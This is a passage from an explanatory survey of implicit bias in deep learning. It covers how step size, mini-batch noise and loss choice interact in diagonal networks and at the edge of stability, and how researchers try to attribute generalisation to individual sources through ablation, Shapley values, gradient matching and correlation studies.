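Madhow and Wang's rate grows with D, but this is consistent with the theorem that depth helps. The rate is an upper bound that has to hold for every function a small network can compute, including those that depth makes less likely. For a particular function, such as one given by a rank-one matrix, the true error can fall with depth while the bound rises.

The same rate grows in proportion to W. With w = 5, d = 3, D = 10 and 50,000 examples, the bound passes 1 at a width of 334, even without the constants and logarithms. An error can never exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing beyond this width. It is therefore compatible with the proof that guess and check does no better than chance in infinitely wide factorisations.

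Width ruined guess and check for matrices but hardly affected it for images, probably because wide random networks give correlated outputs for similar images. Their outputs approach a Gaussian process in which this correlation is strong, so fitting the label of one image also constrains the prediction for a similar one. In a wide random factorisation, different entries of the matrix are uncorrelated, so the known entries do not help to predict the missing ones.

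## How the sources change one another's effect

One source can weaken or reverse the effect of another, even in a model with two weights, so researchers cannot rely on studying the sources one at a time and adding up the results.

### A small start against a large step

In a diagonal network, a small start and a large step pull the two-weight example towards opposite ends of the line of solutions, (0, 2.5) and (5, 0). A simpler version of the network, with wᵢ = uᵢ² and half the squared error as the loss, shows how a large step can override a small start. The sharpness at a solution is

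S = 4·(w1 + 4·w2)

so (0, 2.5), where training from a tiny start with small steps would end, is stable only for step sizes up to 0.05.

Suppose training with η = 0.06 gets close to (0, 2.5). Each step multiplies u1 by 1 − 2ηr and u2 by 1 − 4ηr, where r is the prediction minus the target. While w1 is tiny, w2 ends up alternating between about 3.25 and 1.34. Over two steps the factors for w2 multiply to 1, but those for w1 multiply to about 1.10, so w1 grows by about 10% every two steps. Training can't settle until w2 has fallen to 5/3 or less, and by then the prediction for the new input (2, 1) has risen from 2.5 to at least 5.

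*Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version for one training example with positive inputs. The solution with the smallest l1 norm puts all its weight on the largest input, and the least sharp solution puts it all on the smallest. Neither is necessarily the best predictor. For example, if the true rule is x1 + 2·x2, the best solution is (1, 2), which lies between them.

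They found a similar conflict in real networks. They trained fully connected networks on 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, using full-batch gradient descent from the same small starting weights with many step sizes. The final norm and sharpness barely changed until the step size passed a critical value, about 2 divided by the highest sharpness that gradient flow reaches. Above that value, larger steps gave flatter solutions with larger norms. Convolutional networks, a ResNet and a vision transformer behaved the same way.

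The smallest-norm solutions never had the lowest test error. With the squared error, test error was lowest at an intermediate step size on MNIST, but there was no such pattern on CIFAR-10. A balance between the two biases is therefore only sometimes best.

### What the average input changes

Large steps can also promote sparsity. *Implicit Bias of the Step Size in Linear Diagonal Neural Networks* (2022) proves that when the inputs do not average to zero, large steps can move a diagonal network into the sparse regime, even from a starting scale at which gradient flow would stay in the kernel regime. The proof bounds a weighted l1 norm of any solution where training is stable.

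A simple bound of this kind shows why the average matters. With several training examples, the sharpness at a solution is at least the squared length of the output's average gradient. If input i has average μᵢ over the training set, stability in a diagonal network therefore requires

Σ μᵢ²·|wᵢ| ≤ 1/(2η)

If every average is 1, the bound limits the ordinary l1 norm, so a large step and a small start favour similar solutions. In the two-weight example, the averages are 1 and 2 because there is only one training example. The bound then counts w2 four times as heavily as w1, which is why the large step and the small start conflict.

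If the averages are all zero, the bound gives no information. If there are also many examples and the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, the Hessian at a solution of the network with wᵢ = uᵢ² is nearly diagonal, with entries 4wᵢ, so the sharpness is about four times the largest weight. The weights (4, 0, 0, 0) have a sharpness of about 16, compared with about 4 for (1, 1, 1, 1). Matveev and colleagues likewise find that with Gaussian inputs the sharpness depends mainly on the largest weight. On such data, large steps favour spreading the weight over many inputs. Shifting the inputs by a constant can therefore change whether large steps help to find a sparse rule.

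### Large steps with and without noise

Mini-batch noise also changes what large steps do. Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023), in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, explain this through the starting scale. In the network with wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², gradient flow keeps uᵢ·vᵢ equal to α². A step of finite size instead multiplies this product by

1 − 4η²·gᵢ²

where gᵢ is the gradient with respect to wᵢ. Training then behaves roughly as if input i had started from a smaller scale αᵢ, and inputs with larger gradients get smaller scales.

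Even and colleagues prove that training, if it fits the data, minimises nearly the same function Q as gradient flow, but with these effective scales in place of α. When the scales are small, Q penalises |wᵢ| in proportion to log(1/αᵢ). Q therefore moves closer to the l1 norm if all the scales shrink equally, but becomes a weighted l1 norm that penalises some wᵢ more than others if they shrink unequally.

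In the two-weight example, suppose the effective scales are 0.01 for the first input and 0.0001 for the second. The penalties per unit of weight are then 4.6 and 9.2, so (0, 2.5) and (5, 0) both have a total penalty of 23. If the second scale shrinks further, (5, 0) has the lower penalty.

Full-batch training shrinks the scales very unequally. Suppose the inputs are independent Gaussians with variance 1 and the true rule is x1. With 100 examples, the first full-batch gradient has an entry of about −1 for the first input and entries of about ±0.1 for the others. The squared entry is about 100 times as large for the first input, which is penalised most. The gradient from a single example varies much more. Its average squared entry is 3 for the first input and 1 for each of the others, so SGD with one example per step penalises the inputs more evenly.

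Even and colleagues trained on 20 examples with 30 inputs each, and the true rule used only three of those inputs. As they increased the step size, test loss fell with SGD and rose with full-batch gradient descent. Both effects were strongest just below the step size at which training diverges. Their convergence proof requires smaller steps, so their account of training at the edge of stability is informal.

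*Mind the Drift* (Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) studies the drift, the part of Even and colleagues' formula that the effective scales leave out. The drift depends roughly on the cube of each gradient entry, so the entry's sign matters. It builds up while gradients keep the same sign and largely cancels once they alternate. The scales shrink by an amount that depends on squared gradients, and they keep shrinking in both phases. Early in training, the drift can offset the extra penalty on the inputs that matter.

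One example problem has a sparse solution, (0, 0, 3.1), with sharpness of at least 6.2, and a dense one, (2.19, 2.19, 0), with sharpness of at least 4.4. With a step size of 0.3, the stability limit is 6.7, and full-batch training ended closer to the sparse solution. With a step size of 0.4, the limit is 5, which rules out the sparse solution, and training ended at a denser one. A fairly large step can therefore preserve sparsity if the sparse solution remains stable.

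Noise does not guarantee that training recovers the rule either. In a harder problem with 48 examples and 768 inputs, of which the rule used four, neither gradient descent nor SGD with batches of 12 recovered the rule accurately at a step size of 0.35. Sanyal and colleagues then changed the update so that inputs with larger gradients kept larger effective scales, and training came much closer to the true weights. This result supports their explanation, at least for diagonal networks.

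### How large steps keep noise alive

Mini-batch noise normally disappears as a network fits its training data, which limits how far the noise can push the weights, but large steps can keep it from disappearing. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that, under the squared error, an SGD step equals a full-batch step on randomly altered labels. The variance of these alterations is proportional to the training loss.

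If the step size is large enough, the weights jump back and forth across a valley in the loss, and the loss stops falling. The noise in the gradient then stays roughly constant in size and acts like label noise. It slowly moves the weights towards solutions that use fewer features, even while the loss stays level. When the step size is later reduced, the network fits the data starting from these weights.

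To test this, Andriushchenko and colleagues varied how long the large-step phase lasted. They trained DenseNets, a type of convolutional network, on three image datasets with batches of 256 and no weight decay. The longer the loss stayed on its plateau, the lower the final test error. On CIFAR-100, the test error was about 60% with small steps and 35% with large ones. With near-duplicate features counted as one, a typical image activated 50–60% of the features in a late layer after small-step training and 10–20% after large-step training. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with weight decay had a test error between 12% and 35%, depending on the step size and its schedule.

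Neither SGD nor large steps alone were enough to find the sparsest solution in a diagonal network with 80 examples and 200 inputs, of which the rule used 20. SGD with small steps and full-batch gradient descent with large steps both missed it. The paper acknowledges an exception in the 2022 work on uncentred inputs, where large steps are sufficient.

Large steps can also let a network learn features without starting from tiny weights. In residual networks trained with small steps, the early and middle layers stayed close to their random starting weights, as in the kernel regime. Large steps moved these layers much further.

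These experiments are good evidence that step size affects test error in ordinary SGD, but weaker evidence that sparse features are the reason. Sparsity and test error changed together, and Andriushchenko and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether one causes the other on natural data. Very large steps can also prevent a network from fitting all the training points, as happened in one regression task.

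### Which examples gain at the edge of stability

Step size can also affect different parts of a training set in opposite ways. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 units on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of cars and trucks, using full-batch gradient descent and squared error. When the sharpness first reached the stability limit, they split the run into two copies, one that kept the step size of 0.01 and one that switched to 0.005. Halving the step size doubled the limit from 200 to 400, so the second copy left the edge of stability until its sharpness rose to the new limit.

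The two copies had the same weights, data and history at the split. Kwag and colleagues compared them at equal values of step size times number of steps, so the second copy was not behind merely because its steps were shorter. They tracked four groups of 50 images:

- Inliers are images close to the average of their class, with correct labels.
- Boundary points are images whose nearest neighbours are split almost evenly between the two classes.
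- Input-outliers are typical images with correct labels, altered by pushing them away from the other class. The size of the push is three times the difference between the class averages.
- Output-outliers are typical images with the wrong label.

| Group | Benefits from the edge, squared error | Benefits from the edge, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Inliers | No | No |
| Boundary points | No | No |
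| Input-outliers | Yes | No |
| Output-outliers | Yes | Yes |

With squared error, the loss on both groups of outliers fell faster in the copy that stayed at the edge, while the loss on inliers and boundary points fell faster in the copy that left it. These are medians over five random starts.

The explanation builds on self-stabilisation, in which oscillation at the edge of stability also moves the weights slowly towards lower sharpness. To estimate which groups of examples would have lower loss as a result, the researchers measured how much of each group's gradient pointed along the top eigenvector of the Hessian, the direction in which the weights oscillate. This share was close to 1 for input-outliers when training reached the edge, and below 0.2 for boundary points.

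Kwag and colleagues ran a control experiment to test whether this alignment mattered or whether the images only had to be unusual. They moved the input-outliers by the same distance as before, but each in its own random direction, perpendicular to the difference between the class averages. The images remained just as far from the centre of their class, but their alignment collapsed and the advantage of staying at the edge largely disappeared. When 25 images shift in the same direction, their combined effect on the gradient is about 25 times that of one image, compared with only about five times when the directions are random.

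When the loss was changed to cross-entropy, the gradients of the input-outliers still pointed along the top eigenvector, but they became tiny as the network's probabilities for the correct classes approached 1. At a probability of 0.999, the gradient with respect to the correct class's score has size 0.001, compared with 0.9 for a mislabelled image whose given label has a probability of 0.1. The wrong labels therefore kept their influence, and output-outliers became the only group to benefit from the edge.

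Learning output-outliers faster means memorising wrong labels faster, so this benefit need not improve generalisation. Faster memorisation is compatible with the finding that large steps can stop a network with one input from fitting noisy points, because that finding concerns which solutions are stable at the end of training, whereas Kwag and colleagues measured progress over a limited period.

### When the data change the beneficiary

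With the same network and the squared error, changing the pair of classes also changed which group gained. For cats and dogs, boundary points lay further from the centre of their class than the input-outliers did and benefited most from the edge. When Kwag and colleagues pushed the input-outliers by ten times the difference between the class averages instead of three, the input-outliers again benefited most.

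This may affect how networks classify new images. Kwag and colleagues tested the cat-and-dog networks on 50 boundary images from the test set, with the pixels changed slightly to cause errors. The copy that stayed at the edge was more accurate when boundary points had benefited most in training, and less accurate when input-outliers had. Each result comes from a single random start, so the evidence is preliminary.

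The alignment does not depend entirely on artificial outliers. Across the 10,000 car and truck images, the rank correlation between an image's distance from its class average and its alignment with the top eigenvector rose from −0.11 before training reached the edge to 0.39 at the edge. But distance in pixels is a less reliable guide in other architectures. In a convolutional network both groups of outliers benefited, and in a ResNet the output-outliers benefited most.

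The effect also weakened with more classes. On small ImageNet images, input-outliers still benefited from training at the edge of stability with two or three classes, but with five or ten, halving the step size improved performance on every group. With more classes, several directions of high curvature compete, and the network has already fitted the input-outliers by the time training reaches the edge. The study therefore gives strong evidence of a trade-off in simple full-batch tasks, but it doesn't show that the same groups benefit in ordinary large-scale training.

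Data can also reverse the effect of the optimiser. For example, whether gradient descent or spectral descent generalised better depended on how the noise was arranged. In both cases, knowing which weights a source favours is not enough to predict which examples the network will handle well.

### When the loss function removes or redirects an effect

Step size affects which solution gradient descent reaches in regression with a diagonal network, but with the logistic loss it may affect only the path to the solution. In *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026) study a network with two hidden units, trained on points at −1 and 1 in one class and a point at 0 in the other. As long as the weights stay in a region that contains every perfect classifier, every constant step size leads to the same largest-margin direction. The decision boundaries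 approach −1/2 and 1/2, halfway between the classes.

As with linear classifiers, this holds even for steps above the usual stability limit. Step size can still determine whether training succeeds. If the weights leave the region, both hidden units can become inactive on all three points, and the network then never fits the data.

Whether mini-batch noise matters can depend on the optimiser. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* notes that SGD reaches the largest l2 margin on linearly separable data at any batch size, whereas batch size can change which margin Adam favours.

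The training objective can also change the direction that gradient descent approaches. In adversarial training, the model trains on each input after the small change that most increases the loss. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, prove that for linear classifiers, gradient descent with any constant step size then approaches the direction with the largest margin under the worst allowed changes. If the only example is (1, 2) with label +1 and each input number can change by up to 0.5, the worst case is (0.5, 1.5), so the weights approach the direction (1, 3) instead of (1, 2).

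Feng and Paudice found that in neural networks trained this way, the sharpness rose and then fell well below 2/η instead of staying near it. The step size alone therefore no longer predicts how sharp the solution will be for these networks.

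## Attributing generalisation to one source

When sources of bias change one another's effects, each source may not have a single, well-defined share in a network's accuracy. Researchers have tried to measure these shares by removing a source, replacing it with an explicit penalty, varying several sources together, and comparing a measured property of trained networks with their test error.

### Removing a source

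If a network generalises just as well without a proposed source of generalisation, that source isn't necessary. Geiping and colleagues showed this for mini-batch noise by training networks with full batches. The optimiser is harder to remove, because something has to choose the weights, so researchers usually swap one optimiser for another.

In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang and colleagues trained a VGG13 image network with 11 gradient methods and 2 methods they class as non-gradient. One of the non-gradient methods, ProxProp, finds its search directions by solving least-squares problems. For comparison, they used SGD to train a linear model on pixel values and products of pairs of pixel values. The linear model fitted every CIFAR-10 training image but reached 49% test accuracy, while a ResNet-18 reached 92%. VGG13 did far better than the linear model whichever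 of the 13 methods was used to train it.

Huang and colleagues therefore attribute generalisation more to the geometry of the loss than to "the choice of optimizer alone". Their comparison shows that the model mattered more than the choice among these optimisers. But all the methods improve the weights step by step, so they may share a bias that swapping them doesn't remove. Guess and check has no such bias, but it works only for very small training sets.

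Huang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, with an extra term in the loss that rewarded wrong answers on additional images. This network fitted every training image but had a test accuracy of 28.2%. Ordinary training from the same starting weights reached 97.1%. So the architecture allows solutions that generalise badly, and gradient training finds them when the loss rewards them.

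They estimated that the low-loss region around a good solution had at least 10^10,000 times the volume of the region around a bad one, and suggested that this is why ordinary training avoids bad solutions. However, the bad networks had to fit extra examples, which Fan and colleagues found tends to make a network sharper even when the extra labels are correct. Poor generalisation may therefore not account for the whole difference in volume.

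Removing one source at a time can also give a misleading measure of how much each contributes. Suppose accuracy is 50% with neither of two sources and 90% with either or both. Removing just one leaves accuracy unchanged, so neither gets any credit, although together they add 40 points. If accuracy is instead 90% with both sources and 50% otherwise, removing either one lowers accuracy by 40 points, so their credits add up to 80 points, although together they add only 40.

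### Dividing the credit

Real results show the same difficulty. In Peleg and Hein's task with 16 MNIST images, where chance is 50%, guess and check reached 82.8% accuracy. SGD scored 0.8 points higher than that with large starting weights and 13.5 points higher with standard ones. The optimiser's share of the accuracy above chance was therefore about 2% with large weights and 29% with standard ones, though the architecture and the training images were the same.

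| Method | Large weights (uniform between −1 and 1) | Standard scale |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% | 82.8% |
| SGD | 83.6% | 96.3% |

Guess and check has the same accuracy in both columns because the scale of the weights doesn't affect it.

Going from guess and check with large weights to SGD with standard weights adds 13.5 points. If we switch to SGD first, that adds 0.8 points and the change of scale adds 12.7. If we change the scale first, that adds nothing and SGD adds all 13.5. The difference between the two orders is the interaction:

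96.3 − 83.6 − 82.8 + 82.8 = 12.7

These 12.7 points appear only when both changes are in place. We could attribute all of them to SGD, all to the starting scale, or divide them between the two in any proportion, and the total would still be 13.5 points.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages a source's contribution over all the orders in which the sources could be added. Here it gives SGD (0.8 + 13.5)/2 = 7.15 points and the starting scale (12.7 + 0)/2 = 6.35. It is the only rule that meets four conditions:

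- The credits add up to the total.
- Sources with interchangeable effects get equal credit.
- A source that never changes the result gets none.
- If the result is a sum of two scores, each source's credit is the sum of its credits for the two scores.

These conditions are reasonable, but they split the interaction equally by convention. Nothing about the networks requires an equal split.

The average also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose two changes each halve the test error, so that either one alone lowers it from 40% to 20% and both together lower it to 10%. Their effects are independent when measured as factors, but they interact when measured in percentage points, because each change removes 20 points alone and the two together remove only 30.

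Another problem is that some combinations don't exist. To divide credit between the architecture and SGD using the Shapley value, we need the accuracy of SGD without a network, which nobody can measure. If we call this 50%, SGD's credit with standard starting weights halves, from 13.5 points to (13.5 + 0)/2 = 6.75.

It is safer to state the effect of a change together with the conditions it was measured under. For example, with standard starting weights, replacing guess and check with SGD adds 13.5 points on this task. In a branching experiment, Kwag and colleagues measured such an effect by changing only the step size partway through a run.

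### Replacing a source with a penalty

If a source acts like a penalty on certain solutions, an explicit penalty should be able to replace it. However, adding the suspected penalty to ordinary training is a poor test. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, point out that the penalty may make the loss harder to optimise. It may also have no visible effect because training already favours the same solutions, and nobody can simply turn off this implicit bias.

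Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, instead estimate the penalty from the trained weights, a method they call gradient matching. They assume that the final weights θ̂ minimise the training loss L plus an unknown penalty R. At a minimum the gradients must cancel:

∇L(θ̂) + ∇R(θ̂) = 0

The researcher chooses a family of penalties, such as λ‖θ‖², and finds the strength λ that makes the left side as small as possible. The quality of the fit is

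R²_grad = 1 − ‖∇L + ∇R‖²/‖∇L‖²

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the penalty explains nothing. As a further check, the researcher removes the source, adds the fitted penalty and retrains to see whether the same network results.

For the two-weight example with loss ½(w1 + 2·w2 − 5)², one gradient descent step of size 0.1 from zero leads to (0.5, 1), where the gradient of the loss is (−2.5, −5). The penalty λ‖w‖² has gradient (λ, 2λ) there, which cancels the loss gradient exactly when λ = 2.5. Minimising the loss plus 2.5·‖w‖² therefore also gives (0.5, 1), so this penalty can replace stopping after one step. An l1 penalty has equal gradient entries at this point, and its best fit has an R²_grad of 0.9. After a second and third step, the matching λ for the ‖w‖² penalty falls to 0.83 and then 0.36.

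Rudoler and colleagues tested early stopping in a linear regression with ten weights. In theory, stopping after t steps is equivalent to adding a quadratic penalty, θᵀΛθ, where the matrix Λ depends on t and on the training inputs. This symmetric matrix has 55 free entries, but one trained model supplies only ten equations. They recovered the whole matrix by using ten models trained on the same inputs with different targets.

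A diagonal penalty matrix fitted to a single model differed from the one theory predicts, yet retraining with it gave exactly the same weights as early stopping. Reproducing the weights therefore doesn't show that the fitted penalty is the right one.

Dropout, which sets hidden units to zero at random during training, was a harder case. Rudoler and colleagues trained 480 networks on MNIST and fitted an l2 penalty to each, but R²_grad was low. They then retrained ten of the networks with the fitted penalties instead of dropout. The median test accuracy was 98.345% with dropout, 97.85% with the penalty and 97.86% with neither. A single l2 penalty therefore doesn't explain dropout's benefit in these networks.

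The fitted strengths in this test were only about 10⁻⁹, which points to a more general limitation. Gradient matching applied to final weights can't detect a bias that only selects among perfect fits. When a network fits its training data exactly, the gradient of a loss such as the squared error is zero, so the best-matching penalty strength is also zero. In the two-weight example, gradient descent from zero ends at the least-norm solution (1, 2), but gradient matching gives λ = 0.

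Comparing updates during training avoids this problem. Rudoler and colleagues recovered the strength of Barrett and Dherin's gradient penalty by measuring how far one step of gradient descent departs from gradient flow. This method requires a reference path without the source being measured, which is not always available.

### Penalties with parallel gradients

Gradient matching also can't distinguish between penalties whose gradients point in the same direction. At w = (0.5, 1), the penalties ‖w‖⁴ and 2.5·‖w‖² both have gradient (2.5, 5). Retraining with either penalty, or with the average of the two, gives (0.5, 1).

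If the gradients are nearly parallel, the estimate exists but is unstable. Suppose two penalties have gradients (1, 2) and (1, 2.01), and the target is (2.5, 5). The fitted strengths are 2.5 and 0, but if an error changes the target to (2.5, 5.1), they become −7.5 and 10. Nearly identical training inputs cause the same instability at the interpolation threshold.

Rudoler and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested the method on ReLU networks trained with known l1 and l2 penalties. It accurately recovered moderate penalty strengths. But large penalties pushed most weights below 0.001, where the smoothed l1 penalty they used is also quadratic, so the method couldn't distinguish it from the l2 penalty.

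Using more models can help if their weights differ enough to separate the gradients. Even then, a good fit describes only the combined effect of everything in the training procedure. To attribute that effect to one component, the researcher has to remove the component, and the result may again depend on how it interacts with the others.

### Correlating a property with test error

A different approach is to train many networks and ask which measured property best predicts how well they generalise. Jiang and colleagues did this in the first large study of its kind. They chose three values for each of seven settings, giving 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations: batch size, dropout, step size, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 until the loss reached about 0.01 and compared more than 40 measures with the gap between test and training error. Including repeats and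 a second dataset, they trained over 10,000 networks in total.

A simple rank correlation over all pairs of networks can be misleading. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure that reflected only depth, with networks of equal depth ranked at random, would score 0.362. They therefore also compared networks that differ in one setting at a time and averaged the results over all seven settings, which reduces this measure's score to 0.11.

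| Measure | All pairs | One setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Norm of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Bound based on the layers' spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |

The path norm combines the products of the weights along every path from input to output. A negative score means that networks with a higher value tended to generalise better, the opposite of what a measure of complexity should show.

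Sharpness did well here, but a setting such as step size could change both sharpness and test error without sharpness itself affecting test error. To check for this, Jiang and colleagues tested whether a measure still carried information about generalisation when they held up to two settings fixed. On a scale from 0 to 1, sharpness scored 0.054, while the true generalisation gap with a little random noise added scored 0.164.

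The correlation between sharpness and generalisation is weak evidence of a causal link, because the test leaves at least five settings free to affect both. The test also assumes that the settings influence generalisation only through some measure of complexity. Andriushchenko and colleagues later found that in transformers and fine-tuned models, sharpness predicted generalisation poorly or sharper models generalised better, which suggests that the correlation depends on the kind of network.

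### Averages that hide failures

A measure can predict generalisation well on average and still always be wrong in some cases. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argue that a theory should hold in every setting it claims to cover. They tested 24 measures on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, using about 1.6 million comparisons. Each comparison was between two settings that differed in one respect, with ten random seeds for each. Every measure predicted the wrong direction of change for all the seeds in at least one pair of settings.

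A measure that fails in one setting can still be useful in others, and Dziugaite and colleagues used the failures to find where each measure works. Most measures predicted the effect of more training data well. One flatness measure did well when depth rose from three to four but failed completely when it rose from four to five. Width was hard to study because only 328 of 4,000 comparisons showed a change in generalisation larger than the noise.

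More than one explanation of generalisation can be correct, depending on the range of cases the explanation has to cover. For example, a support vector machine with many more examples than input dimensions generalises because the number of dimensions is small, and its bias towards a large margin is irrelevant. If the number of dimensions grows and the test error stays low, the margin may explain the result.

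The same example shows how a norm can predict test error without causing it. The norm of the fitted weights gives a valid bound on error, and it is low because of how the data and the training rule interact. But multiplying the weights by ten after training changes the norm without changing any classification, so the error stays the same.

### Why no measure works everywhere

Later work explains why these studies didn't find a universal measure. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for overparameterised models, no estimate computed only from the training set and the trained model can be accurate for every training algorithm and data distribution.

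Suppose a network fits all its training data, and there are two extreme possibilities for the true rule. The first rule agrees with the network everywhere, and the second agrees with it only on the training data. Any measure computed from the network and the training set has the same value in both cases, but the test error is close to zero under the first rule and very high under the second.

A measure that also takes the training algorithm into account can be more accurate for some algorithms. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that no such measure can be accurate on every data distribution if the algorithm learns certain rich classes of rules well. They recommend looking for bounds for particular combinations of algorithm and data.

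Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, show how sensitive existing generalisation measures are to the optimiser and step size. They trained ResNet-50s on increasing amounts of Fashion-MNIST. With SGD and a step size of 0.01, the path norm started at about 10⁵ and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam and the same step size, it was near 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. When they reduced Adam's step size to 0.001, it started between 10⁵ and 10⁶ and fell by four orders of magnitude. The test error was nearly the same in all three setups.

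Each optimiser may favour a different norm, so a fixed norm such as the path norm can behave very differently from one optimiser to another. This makes the path norm a poor guide to how much an optimiser's bias helps generalisation, but it does not mean that the optimiser has no bias.

Another bound, based on the weights' distance from zero, changed little between optimisers but had nearly the same values on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though their test errors were very different. Zhang and Louis got better results with a bound based on the probability that random weights fit the training set. It ranked the three datasets correctly and tracked how their errors fell with more data. But this bound doesn't depend on the optimiser, so its success can't show that the optimiser is unimportant.

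### A limit on explanations by penalty

Even when training provably generalises, there may be no penalty that explains why. In *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020) study problems in which each example contributes a convex loss, meaning that every local minimum is a global one. SGD starts at zero, uses each of T examples once and averages the weights along the way. A standard theorem guarantees that its expected loss on new data is within a constant times 1/√T of the best possible. A penalty r can explain this only if no other solution has both a training loss at least as low and a lower r.

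Dauber and colleagues first show that no single penalty can do this for every convex problem. A simplified version of their construction uses two losses:

f₁(w) = ½(w2 − 1)²

f₂(w) = ½·min over a ≥ 0 of [(w1 − a)² + (w1 − a)(w2 − 1) + (w2 − 1)²]

f₁ and f₂ are both zero at every point (a, 1) with a ≥ 0. On f₁, gradient descent from the origin goes straight up to (0, 1), the solution with the smallest l2 norm. On f₂, the gradient at the origin is (−½, −1), so the weights also move to the right. Later the gradient becomes vertical, and the weights stay displaced to the right. With very small steps they end at about (0.19, 1).

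Both endpoints have zero loss under both functions. If r explains the choice on f₁, it can't be higher at (0, 1) than at (0.19, 1). If it also explains the choice on f₂, it can't be lower, so r must be equal at the two points. But a strongly convex penalty, such as the squared l2 norm, would then be lower halfway between them, where the loss is also zero, so it can't explain both choices.

Dauber and colleagues rotate and adjust the second loss, f₂, to extend the argument to every penalty that varies among non-zero weights and meets a mild continuity condition. The argument doesn't contradict the least-norm theorem for linear regression, because f₂ isn't a linear regression loss.

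They then allow the penalty to depend on the data distribution, but not on the training sample. Their construction uses many separate pairs of weights, roughly in proportion to the number of examples. Each example gives SGD one of two losses on one pair, chosen at random. The two losses move that pair in different directions, but both lead to a flat region with the same training loss.

Each push is of the order of the step size η. Over about T pairs, the squared distances add up to about Tη², which stays constant if η is proportional to 1/√T. Two equally likely samples can therefore lead SGD to solutions that are far apart, although each solution would fit the other sample equally well. A strongly convex penalty selects only one point among them, so it can't explain both outcomes.

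For penalties that allow ties, Dauber and colleagues construct a problem where a very large set of solutions is at least as good as SGD's solution in both training loss and penalty. The set is so large that choosing freely among its solutions that fit the data could lead to overfitting on some other convex problem. Every solution in the set may still generalise on the original problem, but the penalty alone doesn't guarantee this, so the explanation must also involve the problem itself.

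These results require the number of weights to be at least a fixed fraction of the number of examples, as it is in overparameterised networks. When examples far outnumber weights, uniform convergence explains why bounded solutions generalise. It is not yet known whether a strongly convex penalty could describe which solution SGD reaches in that case.

For neural networks, the theorems rule out a penalty that works for every problem, since a general theory would also have to cover these convex ones, but they allow a penalty for a particular architecture and kind of data. Diagonal linear networks have one, and Razin and Cohen showed that for matrix factorisation the penalty can't always be a norm. Nobody has yet found such a penalty for the deep networks used on images and text, or proved that none exists.
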